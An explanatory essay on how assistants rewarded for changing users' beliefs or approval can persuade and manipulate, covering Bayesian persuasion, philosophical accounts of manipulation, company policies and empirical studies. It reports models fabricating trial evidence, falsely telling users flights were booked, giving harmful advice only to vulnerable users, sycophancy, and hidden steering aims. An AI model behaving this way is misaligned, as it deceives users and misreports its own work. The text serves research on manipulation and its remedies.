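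### Persuading without lying

An assistant can gain a lot from changing beliefs even if it never says anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions, chooses what to investigate and must report the results honestly. The judge knows all this and reasons perfectly, yet convicts twice as often as she would if she knew who was guilty.

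Their numbers also apply to an assistant rewarded for action. Suppose 100 users each plan to quit a job and trade full time. Each gives their plan a 0.3 chance of working, which is accurate for the group, since 30 of the plans would work and 70 would fail. A user acts if they think the chance is at least 0.5, which makes sense if acting on a bad plan is as bad as passing up a good one. The assistant receives a reward of 1 for each user who acts.

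If the assistant says nothing, nobody acts, but if it runs a perfect test on each plan and reports the result, the 30 users with good plans act.

It can do better with an easier test. Suppose the test passes all 30 good plans and also 30 of the 70 bad ones. In practice, this might mean comparing a trader's returns with a savings account instead of an index fund. Users whose plans fail the test know that their plans are bad, so they don't act. For users whose plans pass, Bayes' rule gives

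P(works | pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That probability is just high enough for users to act. Sixty do, and half of them are making a mistake. If the test passed any more bad plans, the probability would drop below 0.5 and nobody would act, so 60 is the most the assistant can get to act.

| Per 100 users | Say nothing | Perfect test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who act | 0 | 30 | 60 |
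| Mistaken actions | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Average belief afterwards | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average size of belief shift | 0 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

With the easy test, users make the correct decision exactly as often as they would without an assistant. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) prove in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* that the same holds for any number of yes-or-no questions if the answers are independent and the assistant does as well as possible at getting users to say yes. When the answers are related, users' accuracy can improve, but never by more than half.

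Some obvious checks would miss the slant. Everything the assistant reports is true, and its warnings look candid because all the users it discourages really do have bad plans. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who wins credibility in much the same way, by telling some customers that a car isn't for them. A check on the average belief would show no change, because a perfect reasoner's beliefs must average out to the starting point whatever the test.

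In general, the share of users who act can be as high as the starting probability divided by the threshold for acting, which here is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. Users who waited for a probability of 0.75 would act only 40% of the time, and only a quarter of those actions would be mistakes.

If users already leaned towards acting, starting from 0.6, all 100 would act unprompted and 40 would be wrong. A revealing test could only lower the assistant's score, so doing nothing would already be a best-scoring policy. There would therefore be no influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition, even though the reward would favour withholding an answer that would have saved 40 people from a mistake.

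Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that users know how the test works. They show that if users also reason perfectly, no other way of communicating would gain the assistant more. But chatbot users seldom know why an assistant chose one comparison over another. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies people who learn a persuader's methods over repeated rounds. If the persuader wants them to learn, it is limited in how much it can hide. Someone who asks once whether to quit her job doesn't have repeated rounds to learn from. If users mistook the easy test for a perfect one, the assistant could pass every plan and all 100 would act.

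Real people also don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects several equations for how they depart from it. One equation raises the starting odds to a power below 1, to represent people giving too little weight to how likely something was to begin with. With a power of one half, the assistant could pass about 46 bad plans instead of 30. About 76 users would then act, and 60% of them would be wrong.

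Another equation describes people who are slow to change their minds. If users moved only halfway from their starting belief to the one the evidence supports, about 43 would act and 13 of them would be mistaken. So ordinary human error can make the slant more or less effective. Wording can also change beliefs without adding evidence, which *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) calls framing.

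A model can learn the slant without anyone programming it. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models more persuasive in games based on this theory.

### Charging for mistakes

A penalty for lying would change nothing in this example, because the assistant never lies. Suppose the developer instead charges it an amount *c* for each user who acts on a plan that fails. If the test passes all 30 good plans and *b* bad ones, where *b* can be anything from 0 to 30, the total reward is

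30 + *b* − *cb* = 30 + *b*(1 − *c*)

While *c* is below 1, each extra bad plan adds to the total, so the assistant still does best by passing 30 of them. At *c* = 0.5, the easy test yields 45 and the perfect test yields 30. Once *c* exceeds 1, the reward for an action, each bad plan subtracts more than it adds, so slanting no longer raises the total. At *c* = 2, the easy test yields nothing and the perfect test still yields 30.

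A penalty that is too small doesn't reduce mistakes at all. The developer also has to notice the mistakes, and it may take years to find out whether quitting a job was a mistake. If the developer detects only a quarter of the mistakes, the penalty has to exceed 4.

Very large penalties cause trouble when no perfect test exists. Suppose one in ten plans that pass the best available test still fails. A penalty above 10 then makes each action a loss on average, so the assistant scores best if nobody acts, even though nine in ten of these plans would have worked.

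### Accurate answers change beliefs too

Any useful answer changes beliefs, so it may seem unfair to criticise cognitive-state objectives for rewarding such changes. In the example, the perfect test moves users' beliefs by 0.42 on average, nearly twice as far as the easy test. A cap on the size of belief shifts, like the cap on preference shifts that *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes, would restrain the honest assistant first.

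The objectives differ in what determines which way users' beliefs change. Suppose the assistant receives a reward of 1 whenever a user decides correctly. It then receives 100 for using the perfect test, and 70 for either staying silent or using the easy test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow explain this in general by the shape of a graph of the assistant's expected reward against the user's belief. A user who gives the plan a probability *p* of working is right with probability *p* if she acts and 1 − *p* if she doesn't, and she chooses whichever is more likely to be right. If the assistant is rewarded for correct decisions, the graph is therefore a V with its lowest point at 0.5. Full disclosure is optimal for any graph that curves or bends upwards in this way. If the assistant is rewarded for action, the graph is a step, 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. The assistant then gains by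 raising users' beliefs to 0.5, but gains nothing by making them more accurate after that.

With the accuracy objective, the truth determines which way each user's belief should move, so 30 users should move towards certainty that the plan will work and 70 towards certainty that it won't. With the reward for action, a belief at or above 0.5 always earns the assistant more reward than one below it. For curiosity or reflection, many beliefs might earn the same reward, and training will tend to favour whichever is easiest to produce.

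Sometimes that will be the truth, such as a real test for lucky streaks. But an invented test might be more exciting, and the assistant could make one up without knowing anything.

An accuracy objective loses this advantage if the assistant can persuade the person doing the scoring. A rater who marks an answer correct because it sounds authoritative is rewarding the assistant for changing the rater's beliefs.

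The truth also can't determine which way a user's beliefs should change when a question has no correct answer. Whether the trader would prefer a riskier life may be such a question, because quitting could change what she prefers. The cautious employee she is now and the independent trader she might become could give the same advice opposite scores.

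## What separates help with thinking from manipulation

Good teachers and con artists both change what people believe. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes them, and their main proposals differ on whether an assistant that never asserts anything can count as manipulative.

Suppose a developer builds a coach that only asks questions, and trains it to maximise "reflection". A judge model scores each conversation by how many personal considerations the user writes about. During training, questions about people's jobs and hopes draw long, searching answers, while questions about money they have lost draw short ones. So when the would-be day trader opens the app, the coach asks what she would do with her mornings if she worked for herself, and when she last felt proud of her work. It never asks about her worst month, or how an index fund did over the same period. She writes several pages,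 the conversation scores well, and she ends it more certain that she should quit her job, although nobody who built the coach wanted her to.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion usually happen in the open.

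The trader sees every question the coach asks but not the rule that selects them, and she can't easily notice a question that is never asked. The influence therefore seems hidden enough to meet that part of the definition. But the definition also requires intent, and nobody planned the slant. Under a strict reading, the coach isn't manipulating her, at least until someone at the company notices the pattern in the logs and decides to leave it alone.

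In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of the paper's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. The guilt trip can work even if it's obvious to her. In another example, a marketing expert nearing 30 recognises that the baby-product adverts following her around the internet are targeted, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

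Klenk adds that if influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation, it stops counting when the target sees through it. Whether an act is manipulation would then depend on how alert the victim is, and the definition would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by treating a failure to hide the influence as a failed attempt at manipulation. Their answer covers a salesman whose tricks the buyer spots, but not Janice's father, who wasn't trying to hide anything.

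The dispute matters in practice because a developer could fix hidden influence by disclosing it. Even if the coach told users that it picks questions to keep them writing, the trader might still spend her hour writing about free mornings.

### A mistake in the person's thinking

Noggle, in *Manipulation*, instead defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an early version of this idea from 1996. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice.

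The part about attention fits the coach. Its questions may not have given the trader any false beliefs, but she thought hard about her mornings and not at all about her losses.

Someone still has to decide what deserved her attention. In the 1996 version, the standard is the influencer's own. Iago manipulates Othello because he knows that the jealousy he is stirring up has no basis. It's unclear whether a trained model has any view about what a trader should think about. Werner (2024) also argues that an account centred on the influencer must address whether the influencer's view is valid. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which an expert could say that losses and a benchmark matter most in judging whether three good months show skill. But free mornings may be among the most relevant considerations in whether she would enjoy the life. The same line of questioning could therefore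 distort her thinking about her skill and improve her thinking about whether she would enjoy trading.

Noggle's approach also has trouble accounting for manipulation by pressure. A coach that asked "What's stopping you?" every evening might wear a user down without leading her into any mistake. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers more cases but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, doesn't explain what the two have in common.

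### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. One party, M, aims to manipulate another, S, if and only if

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The word "careless" misled readers, because manipulators often plan with great care. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, therefore calls the account the indifference view and restates it so that manipulation doesn't require intent. An influence is manipulative if it has the function of affecting someone and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm is an example, since it picks a video because people are likely to keep watching, whether or not they have any reason to.

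This appears to make every objective that rewards a cognitive state without also rewarding truth manipulative by design. The reward makes producing that state in the user the assistant's function, and training reinforces the replies that score well. If the score doesn't depend on whether a reply reveals reasons, revealing reasons can't be why training reinforced it. Ma and colleagues' fundraiser fits this description closely, because it was rewarded for a pledge regardless of what it had told the donor about the charity.

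Yet adding a truth term wouldn't rule out manipulation. Klenk discusses a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, and who would drop them if something else worked better. The easy test that got 60 people to act on their plans also involved no false statements. Even a reward for correct decisions can fail, because an assistant could earn it by frightening the trader out of a bad plan without showing her what was wrong with it. Klenk classes parents and well-meaning designers of pension defaults as manipulative on similar grounds. The designers may care whether people have good reasons to save, but they choose the default because it works. So these objectives lack a term for revealing reasons, and a check on truth supplies only part of it.

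A defender of the coach could reply that the reward explains only some of its behaviour. HeuristicEdu, for example, improved more from imitating example dialogues than from its reward. The coach's developers may have chosen questions over advice because they think questions help people find their own reasons. This defence is reasonable for a lightly trained system, but it gets weaker with more training, because whenever the question that would best reveal the user's reasons differs from the one that scores highest, training favours the high-scoring one. Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one somebody would choose to reveal reasons. The coach does badly on that comparison, since anyone trying to show the trader her reasons would ask about her losses.

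The defender could also accept the label "manipulative" but deny that it matters much. Klenk doesn't define manipulation as wrong and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children. Klenk also acknowledges the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. Developers can't decide which products to fix using a word that covers both the fundraiser and a parent coaxing a toddler into a coat. The comparison with a reason-revealing method is more useful because it identifies the question the coach should have asked.

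### What the objective alone can show

In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions vary and discuss how someone might measure each, but they don't settle on a definition.

| Axis | What it asks about the coach | How far the objective answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does changing the user raise the reward? | Far, but the training data and the assistant's power over users also matter |
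| Intent | Does the coach reliably pick questions because of their effect? | Not far, because this takes tests of its behaviour |
| Covertness | How much does the user understand about the attempt to influence her? | Hardly at all, because it depends on the product and on her |
| Harm | Is she worse off than she would otherwise have been? | Hardly at all, because it depends on what happens to her and on a judgement of value |

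Incentives are easiest to infer from the reward formula, but the formula can mislead even about them. A language model can learn manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet arguments, even if its training never rewards manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they hold designers responsible either way. One test they discuss is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. To apply this test to the coach, a developer could retrain it on simulated users who write most when discussing losses. If the coach then asked about losses, its earlier choice of questions probably depended on how much people wrote in reply.

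Covertness is hard to measure because users can misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them makes them more likely to say yes. Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about which changes are bad.

Some researchers avoid that disagreement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. They lean towards counting influence as manipulation only if it is covert. They call it persuasion if the person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree. That would make Janice's father coercive, which seems too strong, because she could still have gone to New York.

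### Can anyone avoid steering?

The coach's developer might object that every conversation has to start with some question. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of the nudge with the economist Richard Thaler, defends nudging in a similar way. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), he argues that people always choose within some "choice architecture", so it makes no sense to object to choice architecture in general. For example, a pension form has to enrol people unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or force them to answer. He adds that many nudges are defensible, and some obligatory, whether one cares most about welfare, autonomy or dignity. But he rejects nudges with illicit ends, such as entrenching a government, and wants officials to be transparent and avoid manipulation.

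Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, accepts that some framing is unavoidable but argues that deliberate design can be avoided. Many old cities, for example, grew street by street without a planner, and calling the result "urban planning" explains nothing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a man in a packed subway car can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for shoving a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview. Likewise, the coach has to begin somewhere, but its developer didn't have to choose the starting point based on the length of people's answers.

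Sunstein and Koralus disagree more deeply about personalisation. Warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who neither need nor like them. Sunstein suggests that AI could fit nudges to individuals. Koralus objects that if one person sees a warning and a neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. A general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would give people about as much control as a cookie banner does.

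Koralus worries about autonomy because people partly discover their values by making decisions. An assistant involved in most of someone's decisions could shape the standards they later use to judge its help and decide whether to keep using it. Central guidance could also leave people less able to adapt. A default pension fund may suit today's economy, but someone who has never had to think about pensions is poorly prepared when the economy changes.

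A regulator might remedy the accountability problem by inspecting the rule that assigns the warnings, which it could do even if no two people see the same ones. The regulator would need access to the system, though, and the inspection wouldn't address the worry about values.

### Would a Socratic assistant escape the objection?

Koralus wants AI agents to behave like good philosophy tutors, helping people reach what Koralus calls *erotetic equilibrium*, in which a person's judgement would survive any of an appropriate range of questions. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. Then a friend asks whether a person who glances at a stopped watch that reads noon, when it happens to be noon, knows the time. Most people conclude that the person doesn't, and they drop the definition. The new view is their own even though the question came from somebody else.

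A tutor's opinions affect which questions come up, but the student can still reach different answers. The aim is only that the student's views don't depend on never having faced the obvious questions. By that standard the coach has failed the trader, because one question about index funds might change her mind.

Koralus recognizes that a question can manipulate and warns that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher." A reward for asking Socratic questions would run into this problem, because a judge model that scores transcripts for probing questions would probably have given the coach a high score.

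A developer could try to reward equilibrium more directly by having the trader answer new questions after the conversation and rewarding the assistant if her decision stayed the same. But her decision would also stay the same if the assistant had taught her to dismiss objections. Koralus's version of equilibrium requires people to stay responsive to questions that could change their minds, so the developer would have to judge how well she had considered each question, which brings back the problem of measuring reflection.

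Someone would also have to write the fresh questions, and if the company did, it would again be a central choice architect, using questions where a government might use defaults. Koralus proposes that users own and configure their assistants, take their sets of questions from communities they choose to join, and be able to pick among competing products. This would address much of the complaint about central control.

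It wouldn't restore the shared experience. Koralus also wants the assistant to be highly personalised, so two neighbours would get different questions and neither could easily tell what was missing. Competition may not help much if people prefer assistants whose questions they enjoy. Rewarding Socratic inquiry therefore isn't enough to answer Koralus's objection. Much depends on who chooses the questions and whether anyone can find out which ones the assistant avoids.

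### Steering that people can accept

Few people would call it manipulation when a physics teacher asks students for a prediction before giving the answer, even though the teacher is withholding information and steering the class. The students know that the teacher has the answer and can expect to hear it eventually, and the teacher chose the question because it helps them see why the answer is right. On Klenk's account, that reason for choosing the question is enough to show that the teacher isn't manipulating them.

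People also ask others to push them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Even manipulation may be acceptable. Susser and colleagues think that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, but that its benefits could justify it. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics who blame online manipulation for a loss of autonomy need evidence that it causes one.

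The request has to match the push. If the trader has already decided to resign and wants help going through with it, an assistant can reasonably hold her to a date. She hasn't thereby asked it to raise her opinion of her own talent. For her agreement to mean much, she would need to know:

- which state of mind the developer rewards, and what sign of it the software counts
- whether some conclusions earn more than others
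- which methods the assistant may use, including holding back answers and avoiding subjects
- who gains if it succeeds
- how to stop it and get a straight answer

In an honest notice, the developer would explain that the coach favours questions that get people writing and may skip subjects, such as losses, on which they write little. "This app helps you reflect" covers almost none of that. Training can produce a slant that nobody was looking for, and the developer can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed, so it would have to test the coach before asking for anyone's consent.

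Consent given once may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, then asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The first question has the same weakness as initial reward and the second has the same weakness as final reward, but asking both at least shows when a person's answers conflict. Children are a harder case because a parent or school can agree to a tutor that withholds answers, but the child still can't tell an exaggeration from a fact.

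Disclosure also has limits for adults. The marketing expert in Klenk's example knew more about targeted advertising than any notice could have told her, but the adverts still affected her.

### The written rules

European Union law bans only some of what philosophers count as manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, one that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold for harm.

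The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so showing that nobody wanted the trader to quit wouldn't be a complete defence. Losing her salary and savings might well count as significant harm. It would be much harder to show that questions a friend could have asked amount to a manipulative technique. A tutor that exaggerates to make a child curious would almost certainly fall below the harm threshold.

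Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that developers shouldn't wait for harm on that scale. They think the process of manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and that small harms to individuals can add up across a society. They therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and actions change.

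AI companies' own rules have no such threshold. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Under the spec, the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, such as by emphasizing points selectively or leaving out viewpoints. The spec also discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the purpose is to help people make their own best decisions, although developers and users can override most of the guidelines within limits that OpenAI sets.

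The coach's silence about losses looks like selective emphasis. But "an agenda of its own" is an odd way to describe a goal that a developer chose, and the developer could argue that the coach has no agenda about whether anyone quits.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list clearer guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false or unsupported premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but no change to the rules on manipulation. The guidance on premises still matters for an assistant that only asks questions, because "What makes you good at trading?" assumes without evidence that the user is good at trading.

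Anthropic's January 2026 constitution permits Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This test may catch a deliberate trick, but a model trained like the coach might be unable to identify why it chooses one question over another, and so have nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing.

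Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not optimise for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about someone is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude need not teach a programmer who just wants working code. Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

Both companies' documents mainly describe how a model should behave. A developer could copy those rules into the coach's system prompt and still train the coach on a reward that makes it avoid asking about losses.

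## Models trained or instructed to change minds

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Boyi Wei and colleagues similarly gave models instructions that conflicted with their reward. The prompt told the models to be honest, but they fabricated more evidence when rewarded for shifting a listener's beliefs.

### A prosecutor rewarded for belief shift

The experiment uses records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A language model plays the prosecutor and gets a list of the evidence. A second model plays a juror who knows the charge but sees only the evidence the prosecutor presents. The prosecutor makes three speeches, and after each one the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

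reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only rewards the model for laying out its answer correctly. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant committed the crime. The researchers wrote two jurors, a neutral one who starts at a probability of 0.5 and a stubborn one who starts at 0.1 and demands overwhelming proof.

Before training, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9, but the number of claims it made up also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The neutral juror was easier to convince, and the model trained against that juror made up facts less often, in 73% of trials by the end, compared with nearly all trials for the stubborn juror. Making up facts also spread to settings outside the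 training, in which the model played a house seller or a nutritionist.

In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained model told the juror about a handwritten note found in a back room and a surveillance video from the pub. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist when the trial took place, in 1913 or earlier.

Real jurors would presumably question the video, but the simulated juror was told that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". The experiment therefore can't show how well invented evidence works on people. It does show that training can find and reinforce false claims that persuade a simulated juror, even when the prompt asks for honesty.

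The reward treated honest and dishonest success alike, so training could settle on whichever was easier to discover. The researchers sorted persuasive tactics into 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned ones, and checked which went with a higher final belief in 8,800 trials, after allowing for the strength of each case. Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, though logical argument also went with higher beliefs.

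The researchers also tested whether the model could recognise its own inventions. They collected made-up claims from the start, middle and end of training, then asked each version of the model whether the claims were facts of the case. They counted a claim as deception if the model recognised it as unsupported and as hallucination if it didn't, and they found both. Later inventions were more blatant and so easier to recognise, but the trained model was worse at recognising made-up claims from any stage. It did worse still when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor. A developer who tested such a model only for deliberate lying would miss some of its false claims.

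### What reduced the inventions

A prompt that defined all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones reduced the use of those 11 by only 6% in the 4B model before training began. Having the model first imitate example speeches free of the forbidden tactics reduced their use further, but most of this benefit was lost during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its speech.

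Teaching the model to detect fabrications didn't help either. It learned to identify them almost perfectly but used misaligned tactics about as often as before. It still earned a higher reward for a made-up fact that convinced the juror.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic that a judge model found in the speeches. This cut the 4B model's use of those tactics by 57%, or by 72% if the model had first imitated clean speeches from GPT-5.4-mini. But persuasiveness improved less, with the belief shift growing by 27% and 31% in these two runs, compared with about 75% in the original run, which had a plainer prompt and no penalty.

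The judge marks each tactic only as present or absent, so a model that has made up one fact can make up five more without a larger penalty. A fabrication also still increases the net reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. Distortions of the evidence did prove harder to remove than coercive language.

Even a prosecutor that used none of the 11 tactics would earn its reward by getting the juror to believe in guilt. The list of acceptable tactics is also generous, since it includes time pressure and presenting information that confirms what people already believe.

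### Rewarding the user's approval

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on the user's approval, a cognitive-state objective that sounds much more innocent. Unlike the prosecutor's reward, approval doesn't specify what the user should end up believing.

In an early simulation study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' ratings. The model behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was telling users that it had booked their flights when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error themselves and gave poor ratings when told about it. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users to go back to drugs or violence if they seemed to want encouragement.

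The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users sensible people who rewarded good advice. The other 2% were gullible or dependent and rewarded the model for agreeing with them. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from their background details and gave harmful advice only to the vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

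The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model then began to talk people out of travelling. For instance, it asked whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in this weather, a question that asserts almost nothing and that the filter let through.

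All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to find such users during training if they exist, but not how many there are. The researchers call one of their settings unrealistic because users in it who did something harmful then had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly.

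In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It calls this an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

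OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. A trial that measures users' approval can't reveal that a model has become sycophantic. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

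Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report what happened when Meta trained on approval deliberately and measured the result. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart and added that prediction to its existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. It then compared three versions on live users:

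| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The more weight Meta put on hearts, the lower the model scored on helpfulness, and both versions trained on hearts did somewhat worse on safety. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" It had learned to imitate the end of a pleasant conversation, because that is when users often leave a heart.

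Han and colleagues didn't measure what users believed, so their trial can't show whether the cheerful versions changed anyone's mind. It does show that the effects of such a reward persist with real users, and that a weight of 0.3 is enough to produce them even when the model is also rewarded for helpfulness and safety.

### Political persuasion with real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on belief change in people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which in most cases had been instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the persuasive conversations moved people 9.4 points more than the control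 group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained.

To make some of the models more persuasive, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Like reinforcement learning with a reward for persuasion, this method selects for persuasive replies, but it doesn't alter the chatbot itself.

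For two open-weight Llama models, the method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It raised the smaller model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. For commercial models it added only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much. Having the Llama models imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasion but raised their accuracy by 4.9 points.

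Selecting for persuasion reduced accuracy slightly, and other changes reduced it far more. The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Under that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders can't tell which part of OpenAI's training was responsible.

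False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were true. The Old Bailey results, in which fabrication went with larger belief shifts, may still be consistent with this. The prosecutor had only a short list of real evidence, and the juror had been told to believe everything, so the quickest way to make more claims was to invent them. A chatbot discussing immigration can draw on everything it has learned, and may start making errors only after it has already given many facts. Neither study tests this explanation.

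Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied. Participants were paid, though, and talked for nine minutes on average. People who could leave at any time might end the conversation before hearing that many claims.

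### Hidden aims in everyday advice

A model can have this kind of influence without being trained for it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. For some participants, the researchers had given the model a hidden aim. Harmful aims included making the user dependent on the AI and steering them towards spending money. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging support from friends or pointing out cheaper options. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. One statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

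Models with a hidden harmful aim moved people about 10 points in the intended direction, while models with a hidden prosocial aim barely moved them, and possibly slightly in the wrong direction. Giving the model a profile of the user's personality and values made no significant difference. With no hidden aim, the average shifts were −0.5 and 3.5 points.

Harmful persuasion may not be inherently stronger. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already leaned towards the prosocial view and had less room to move. The wording of the statements may also matter. In the examples they give, the harmful assistant mostly had to get people to agree with something mildly appealing, such as that AI can offer emotional support, while the prosocial assistant had to make them doubt it.

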